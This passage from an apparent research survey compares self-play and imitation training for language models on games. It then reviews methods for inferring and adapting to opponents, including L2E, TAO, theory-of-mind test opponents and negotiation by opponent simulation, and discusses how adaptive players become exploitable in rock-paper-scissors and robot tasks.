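Imitation training, in which the model had no opponent, produced 17 points of the total gain of 19.4. Format alone cannot explain this, since imitating the moves without the reasoning severely damaged performance, after which the model answered almost immediately in 99.9% of cases. The written reasoning seems to matter most, and it need not come from games. For Mistral Nemo, one of the three other models that Li and colleagues tested, training on reasoning problems worked better than training on GameSmith's games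 by 5.8 points, although preparing those problems required known correct answers.

Using a wider variety of games helped more here than in SPIRAL. With the number of recorded games held constant, the Qwen model trained by imitation scored 59.1 with four families of related games and 63.5 with 23 families. Recording more than about 1,000 games made almost no difference. Because this comparison involves only imitation, an adapting opponent cannot explain the benefit of variety.

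### How much self-play added

Self-play after imitation added 2.4, 2.8, 0.9 and 0.3 points on the four models that Li and colleagues tested. They chose one of several evaluated checkpoints from each self-play run, but always used the final checkpoint from imitation. This selection could account for the 0.3-point gain. It is less likely to explain the 2.4-point gain, since that model, the smaller Qwen, stayed above its starting score at every checkpoint they evaluated.

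They also ran self-play on SPIRAL's three games, after imitation training on the same games. Self-play added between 0.2 and 1.9 points, far less than the roughly ten points that Liu and colleagues reported for the Qwen base models. The starting models and benchmarks differed, so this was not a failed replication, but it does suggest that self-play and imitation teach a base model many of the same things.

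The gain also depended on how the method calculated the expected result b. With hundreds of variants, the model meets each one so rarely that SPIRAL's running averages become outdated. GameSmith's method combines recent results with a prediction:

$$b=\frac{n\,\bar{R}+\kappa\,m}{n+\kappa}$$

Here R̄ is the average of n other results from the same game and role in the current batch, m is a prediction based on the game's rules and size and the player's role, and κ sets how much the prediction counts. With n = 4 and κ = 4, the average and the prediction each get half the weight. The method also subtracts an estimate of how good the current position is. On the smaller Qwen model, these changes raised the gain from self-play from 0.2 points to 2.4. The opponent was the model's current self in both cases, so an adapting opponent was not enough on its own to produce most of the gain.

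To test whether the models had become better players, Li and colleagues also matched them against Qwen3-4B-Instruct in best-of-three series. The games were 54 held-out variants from 18 of the game families, closely related to the games in GameSmith's training set. Self-play raised the share of series won from 39.7% to 42.5% for the GameSmith model and from 26.7% to 33.5% for the one trained on SPIRAL's games. Both still lost more series than they won.

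None of GameSmith's main comparisons replaces the opponent in the self-play stage with a frozen one. The causes of improvement also remain poorly understood in a related kind of self-play, where a model writes problems and then solves them, according to *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025).

A useful control would be to train against a frozen copy of the starting model, which would at least begin as an even match. A better control would be to save the sequence of opponents from one self-play run and train a second learner against it, starting from the same model and playing the same number of games. The opponents would grow stronger on the same schedule but would not respond to the second learner. If the second learner did as well as the first, the benefit would come from facing gradually stronger opponents. If it did worse, the likely reason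 would be that its opponents did not adapt to it.

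## Whether learners infer how an opponent behaves

A learner can beat an opponent without knowing how that opponent works. Four abilities are easy to confuse, and each needs its own test:

- **Scoring well:** earning more than a player that ignores the opponent's behaviour.
- **Predicting the next action:** giving accurate probabilities for the opponent's next move.
- **Identifying the type:** working out which policy or learning rule the opponent follows.
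- **Tracking beliefs:** estimating what the opponent currently expects the learner to do.

### Winning without a model of the opponent

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tests these abilities in a small game of hide-and-seek, unrelated to OpenAI's simulation with boxes and ramps. In each round, the seeker and the hider choose one of two places at the same time. The seeker earns a point if both players choose the same place and loses a point otherwise, and the hider's score is the reverse.

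One of the opponents follows a win-stay, lose-shift rule, repeating its choice after a win and changing it after a loss. Suppose the learner is the seeker and has just chosen place A. If the opponent also chose A, it lost and will move to B. If it chose B, it won and will stay there. Its next choice is B in both cases, so the seeker wins every round after the first by alternating between A and B. Alternating also works for a hider. It requires no attention to the opponent's moves or type, and this opponent has no beliefs to track.

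In one set of 20 matches against this opponent, each lasting 50 rounds, the language model Qwen2.5-72B scored exactly 48 points in every match. A player that alternates also scores 48 if it loses only the first round, but the model may have used another rule, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

A good score doesn't require accurate forecasts either. With two hiding places, a seeker that puts the chance of the opponent choosing A at 51% looks in the same place as one that puts it at 99%. A model can also fail to act on its own forecast. Xie and colleagues had the smaller Qwen2.5-7B write down its forecast of the opponent's next move and then its own best reply. The reply fitted the forecast in 959 of 1,000 decisions as hider, but in only 394 of 1,000 as seeker.

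### Recurrent policies and random opponents

The simplest way to train a learner to adjust to its opponent is to give it a memory and a new opponent in every episode. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses a recurrent network that receives observations of the game but not the opponent's identity. The only training signal is the game's reward, which the network can increase only by responding to what it has observed so far. The agents that learned to cooperate through in-context inference trained in much the same way.

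Learners can be trained to infer how an opponent behaves only if their training opponents differ, and ordinary training may not produce enough variety. In the stag hunt, an example Tang and colleagues use, two players who both hunt the stag earn 4 points each, and two who both catch hares earn 1 each. If only one hunts the stag, that player loses 10 and the other earns 3. Hunting the stag together and catching hares together are both equilibria, but gradient training from random starting policies reaches the stag hunt at most 16% of the time. Tang and colleagues instead train policies on versions of the game with random payoffs. With ten versions, the chance that at least one pair learns to hunt the stag is over 99%. They then use the resulting policies as training opponents.

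*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measured how well such training transfers. Its benchmark uses the 43 competition programs later used to test CSRO. Some always make the same move, others try to predict the opponent, and the strongest also account for how the opponent might be predicting them.

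They trained a recurrent network with a standard reinforcement learning method against a program drawn at random for each game of 1,000 throws. It learned to win by about 220 points on average. When they trained it on 33 of the programs and tested it on the other ten, across 50 different splits, it won by 120 to 130 points, more than half its earlier margin. Networks that trained only against a similar learner won by at most 18 points.

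Lanctot and colleagues then added a second output to the network and used the correct labels to train it to identify the current opponent. This raised the average result by roughly 11 to 16 points, so training the network to identify opponents helped it respond to them.

In a separate test, a network predicted a program's next move from the last 20 throws. It was right 69% of the time in games among the 30 programs it had trained on and 56% in games among 13 held-out programs; guessing would be right 33% of the time. Most of the drop came from predicting an unfamiliar program, and little from that program facing an unfamiliar opponent. The network had therefore learned patterns that many programs share, as well as habits specific to the ones it had trained on.

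Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, could infer how an opponent behaves without any training on the game. It read the moves so far, predicted the opponent's next move and played the move that beats it. It won by 201 points on average, which was better than most of the learners in the 2023 study.

### Learning to adjust in a few steps

A second approach lets the learner change its weights after meeting a new opponent and trains it to make that change effective. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. In *L2E* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), the learner starts from base weights θ, plays a few games against opponent i and takes a gradient step:

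$$\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$$

Here L<sub>i</sub> is the negative of the learner's expected return against that opponent. Training then chooses the base weights that give the best results after this step:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$$

The base policy may therefore play poorly at first, as long as it improves quickly. L2E also generates its own training opponents. Some learn to do well against the learner after it has adjusted to them, and others receive a bonus for playing differently from earlier opponents.

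Wu and colleagues tested the method on Leduc poker, allowing three gradient steps against each opponent. The table compares its average returns with those of MAML, an earlier meta-learning method trained on hand-written or random opponents, and those of a method that fits an explicit model of the opponent and learns a response to it.

| Opponent | L2E | MAML | Explicit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.42 | 1.27 | 0.30 |
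| Always calls | 1.34 | −0.23 | −0.01 |
| Plays according to its hand | 0.38 | −1.42 | −0.13 |
| Near-equilibrium | −0.03 | −0.77 | −0.36 |
| Sees all the cards | −1.15 | −2.93 | −1.82 |

L2E did best against every opponent except the random one. MAML did better there, possibly because its training opponents were random. The explicit model probably did poorly because a few games provide too little data to fit it. L2E doesn't predict the opponent's moves or name its type, so these results are evidence only of the first ability.

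### Transformers that read past games

A transformer can adjust without changing its weights if its input includes the opponent's earlier games. Jing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning*, call their version TAO. It learns from recorded games in three stages:

1. An encoder turns each recorded game into a list of numbers that describes the opponent. Its inputs are the opponent's observations, actions and rewards.
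2. A second network receives descriptions of several games by the same opponent and learns to imitate a policy close to the best response.
3. During play, both networks keep their weights, and the encoder reads the opponent's most recent games.

The encoder has two training signals. It must produce a description that helps another network predict the same opponent's actions in a different game, and it must give games by the same opponent similar descriptions. For two games i and j by one opponent, with descriptions z<sub>i</sub> and z<sub>j</sub>, the second signal reduces

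$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/p)}{\sum_{l\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_l/p)}$$

where the sum runs over the other games in the training batch and p sets how sharply the loss separates them. When Jing and colleagues removed one signal at a time, results almost always suffered more without this one. Telling opponents apart thus seems to matter more for choosing a response than being able to imitate them, which fits the benefit of naming opponents in rock-paper-scissors.

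In the tests, the opponent switched to another fixed policy every 50 episodes without warning. The table shows average returns in a three-player game with continuous movement. Five of the eight opponent policies had appeared in training.

| Method | Familiar opponents | Held-out opponents |
|---|---|---|
| TAO | 105.6 | 109.5 |
| TAO without the encoder's separate training | 69.3 | 81.5 |
| LIAM, which learns to reconstruct information about the opponent | 83.6 | 60.5 |
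| DRON-MoE, which uses hand-chosen features of the opponent | 94.2 | 20.5 |
| Prompt-DT, which reads only the learner's own past play | 66.9 | −10.1 |

DRON-MoE scored almost as well as TAO against familiar opponents but fell behind against held-out ones. TAO scored higher against held-out opponents than against familiar ones, but that doesn't mean it inferred their behavior better, because they may have been easier to beat. With a different split of familiar and held-out opponents, LIAM and TAO both scored 33.5 against the familiar ones, but LIAM scored 17.1 against the held-out ones and TAO scored 39.2.

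TAO's theoretical guarantee of recognising an opponent covers only policies from its training set. Each test opponent kept the same policy for 50 episodes, so the results show that TAO quickly recognises a new fixed policy, but not that it can respond to an opponent that is learning. Needing access to the opponent's records is a further limitation. *TransAM* (2025) criticises earlier methods for relying on other agents' trajectories and making too little use of the learner's own actions.

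Other transformers predict the opponent's moves explicitly. The one in *Self-Confirming Transformer for Belief-Conditioned Adaptation in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) first predicts the opponent's move from a partial view of the game, then uses the prediction to choose its own. *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search*, a follow-up to TAO by Jing, Liu and colleagues, adds a search at decision time and a component that imitates the opponent.

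### Opponents with known beliefs

To test whether a learner tracks an opponent's beliefs, an experimenter has to know what those beliefs are. Xie and colleagues therefore used simulated opponents that update their beliefs by known rules. The opponents are called ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2, after theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think. ToM0 estimates how often the learner chooses each place. ToM1 treats the learner as a ToM0 player that is estimating ToM1's own habits, and ToM2 allows for the learner playing as either ToM0 or ToM1. In every round, the simulator records the opponent's belief about the learner's next choice and the probability of each choice the opponent could make.

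They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 9,600 decisions from recorded games against six opponents, labelling each decision with the best reply to what the opponent had done. The model then played new matches, 20 in each role. Against ToM2, one of its training opponents, the original model had averaged −13.5 when seeking and −14.4 when hiding, while the fine-tuned model averaged +2.3 and −1.2.

A player that chose at random would average 0 against any opponent, though its average over 20 matches would typically differ from 0 by about 1.6. The training therefore stopped ToM2 from exploiting the model, but there is little evidence that the model learned to exploit ToM2. Against GPT-5.4, which was not a training opponent, the model scored +1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider, which means GPT-5.4 found it in about 65% of rounds.

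Reinforcement learning gave similarly uneven results. After 600 updates of training with rewards for correct predictions and replies, another version of Qwen2.5-7B scored +38.3 as seeker and +33.4 as hider against win-stay, lose-shift. It scored only +1.0 and +0.5 against ToM2, and −8.6 and −17.5 against GPT-5.4. No matching test was run before this training, so the gain is unknown.

Asking a model to reason about its opponent before choosing did not reliably help either. When GPT-5.4 first had to write down the opponent's strategy, the opponent's next move and the best reply, its score against ToM2 rose by 9.0 points as hider, but the 1.7-point gain as seeker was within the variation between matches. With the same format, Qwen2.5-32B scored about 27 points lower as seeker and 32 lower as hider against a win-stay, lose-shift opponent. Writing out a theory of the opponent may have replaced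 a simple habit that worked, but the prompts in the Qwen comparison also differed in other ways.

### Forecasts with and without a description

Xie and colleagues then tested the model's forecasts on recorded games, where its answers could not affect later play. They measured error as the squared difference between the forecast and the opponent's true probability, averaged over decisions.

A version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on good replies played better than the original model, but its forecasts were still not useful. On six short matches, its forecast error was 0.131, compared with 0.168 for the original model and 0.052 for always answering 50%. The fine-tuned model's reports of the opponent's beliefs were also less accurate than a constant answer.

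They then trained separate versions of the model directly on the opponent's probabilities. With a description of the opponent in the prompt, the error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. The description gave the opponent's type and settings but not its current beliefs or the rules for updating them. On new matches, the trained model's error was 0.012 with the description and 0.052 without it, which correspond to typical errors of roughly 11 and 23 percentage points. The model had learned to forecast a known kind of opponent, but not to work out from the history which kind it faced.

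Part of this came from the training data. Xie and colleagues continued training two copies of the model for the same number of updates. The first copy always received the description, while the second received it only half the time. Without a description, the second copy's error was 0.034, compared with 0.049 for the first. The second copy forecast ToM1 and ToM2 better in both roles but ToM0 worse. Neither copy played live matches, so it is unknown whether the better forecasts would have improved the second copy's score.

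GPT-5.4 had similar difficulty estimating an opponent's beliefs. When it was given the opponent's exact update rules, its probabilities were almost perfect on 96% of decisions, so it could do the calculation. When it was given neither the rules nor the opponent's type, its reports of the opponent's beliefs had an error of 0.027, about twice the error from giving the same answer every time.

Xie and colleagues then replaced the model's own estimates with the opponent's true beliefs. On the same 54 decisions, the model chose the better place 96% of the time, up from 67%, and its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015. True beliefs also led to better choices than beliefs taken from other matches, so the content of the beliefs mattered, not just their presence in the prompt. But using a correct belief takes little insight. A seeker that expects the hider at A will probably go there, so the hider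 should choose B.

The history contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted. Given the same moves, a predictor trained on other games of this kind had a forecast error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 had no such training, so the comparison doesn't show that it couldn't learn the task. All of these results come from one game with two actions, and the Qwen fine-tuning used a single random seed.

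### Simulating the opponent in a negotiation

When the moves are sentences, a learner rarely sees the same one twice, so it can't just count how often an opponent makes each move. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, study language models that negotiate repeatedly with the same partner. In one game, a seller with a secret production cost and a buyer with a secret budget try to agree on a price. In the other, the players trade resources they value differently.

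Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash played 20 rounds of the first game and could read all their earlier negotiations, but they mostly failed to improve. Seven prompts each set a fixed style, such as "cunning", "desperate" or tit-for-tat, and none was best against all the others.

The method that Liu and colleagues propose adapts fictitious play to language without changing any weights:

1. A language model reads the earlier negotiations, summarises the opponent's habits and then plays the opponent's part. If it is unsure how the opponent would respond, it leans towards a reply that favours the learner, which encourages the learner to try new approaches.
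2. Another model proposes several strategies and writes a message for each.
3. The two models play out the rest of the negotiation after each message.
4. The learner sends the message with the best simulated result.

Liu and colleagues report significant improvement over repeated play in both games, compared with several other methods. Their method must predict the opponent's replies, but it does not need an accurate account of the opponent's beliefs.

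It also treats the opponent as stationary, because the simulated opponent imitates average behaviour over all past negotiations. Suppose a seller with a cost of 40 makes one offer per negotiation, and the buyer accepts prices up to 60 in the first ten negotiations but only up to 50 afterwards. A seller that gave all past responses equal weight would keep asking for 60 in the next ten negotiations and sell nothing. Only then would asking for 50 look equally profitable. A language model reading the history might detect the change sooner.

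Liu and colleagues point out that an average can still support adaptation, because a randomised form of fictitious play has low external regret even against an opponent that changes. Their proof covers games with few possible moves and exact calculations, not the language model version. The simulation also predicts replies only within one negotiation, not whether a hard bargain will make the buyer tougher in later ones.

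### How adapting makes a player exploitable

A player that fits its behaviour to one opponent gives another opponent something to exploit. In the rock-paper-scissors benchmark, this risk grows as the fit becomes more detailed. Lanctot and colleagues tested learners that keep a separate record for each recent history and minimise either external regret or swap regret within each record. The table gives each learner's average result over 1,000 throws and its largest average loss to any one program.

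| Throws remembered | External regret: average | External regret: worst loss | Swap regret: average | Swap regret: worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 26 | 63 | 22 |
| Last one | 170 | 64 | 168 | 48 |
| Last two | 174 | 122 | 174 | 100 |

Remembering one throw nearly tripled the average result, while remembering a second barely raised it further and roughly doubled the worst loss. Low swap regret reduced the losses with almost no drop in the average, as the theory of steering would suggest. Another version with low swap regret chose among a few simple suggestions, such as beating the opponent's last move, instead of keeping nine records. It averaged 157 and lost at most 16.

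At the other extreme, R-NaD, which aims for an equilibrium, did about as well on average as playing random moves. It was fairly hard to exploit but didn't take advantage of its opponents' weaknesses.

An older method called restricted Nash response finds a compromise by assuming that the opponent will usually keep to its habits but will sometimes choose the most damaging reply. Suppose the opponent from the introduction, which plays rock 60% of the time, keeps to this mixture in 70% of rounds and best-responds in the rest. The learner's best policy is then to play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. On average, this policy earns 0.27 points a round against the opponent's usual mixture and loses at most 0.33 if the opponent changes its play. A learner that mixed paper with equilibrium play to earn the same 0.27 could lose 0.67.

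Lanctot and colleagues borrowed this idea for PopRL, which trains a network partly against the 43 programs and partly against another learner of the same kind. PopRL averaged 258 points with a worst loss of 11, close to the second-best program in the benchmark, but it couldn't beat the top two. It was tested against the same programs it trained on, so these figures don't measure transfer to new opponents.

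Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, apply a related principle when the learner has only a limited record of its opponent's play. They first train five policies for each side against one another, which tends to make them hard to exploit. They then build a model of the new opponent that fits the recorded moves while staying close to the five opponent policies, and train the learner against this model. With little data, the model resembles a generally strong opponent, and with more it can move towards the actual one. They also keep training the model to beat the learner, which made little difference against a fixed opponent but could be critical against one that changed.

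Staying close to a strong opponent doesn't guarantee safety in every game. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a model that plays rock even slightly too often is to always play paper, which is fully exploitable. Protection therefore also depends on how far the learner moves towards a best response.

Shen and How tested adaptation and safety at the same time. The learner and its opponent controlled different joints of one simulated robot, with the learner trying to move it forward and the opponent backward. They trained an exploiter against the frozen learner, then let the learner adapt to it from recorded play while a second exploiter trained against the learner as it changed. They report that the learner adapted to the first exploiter and remained hard for the second to exploit. But the second exploiter started as a copy of the first, so it may have been less likely to find a different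 kind of attack.
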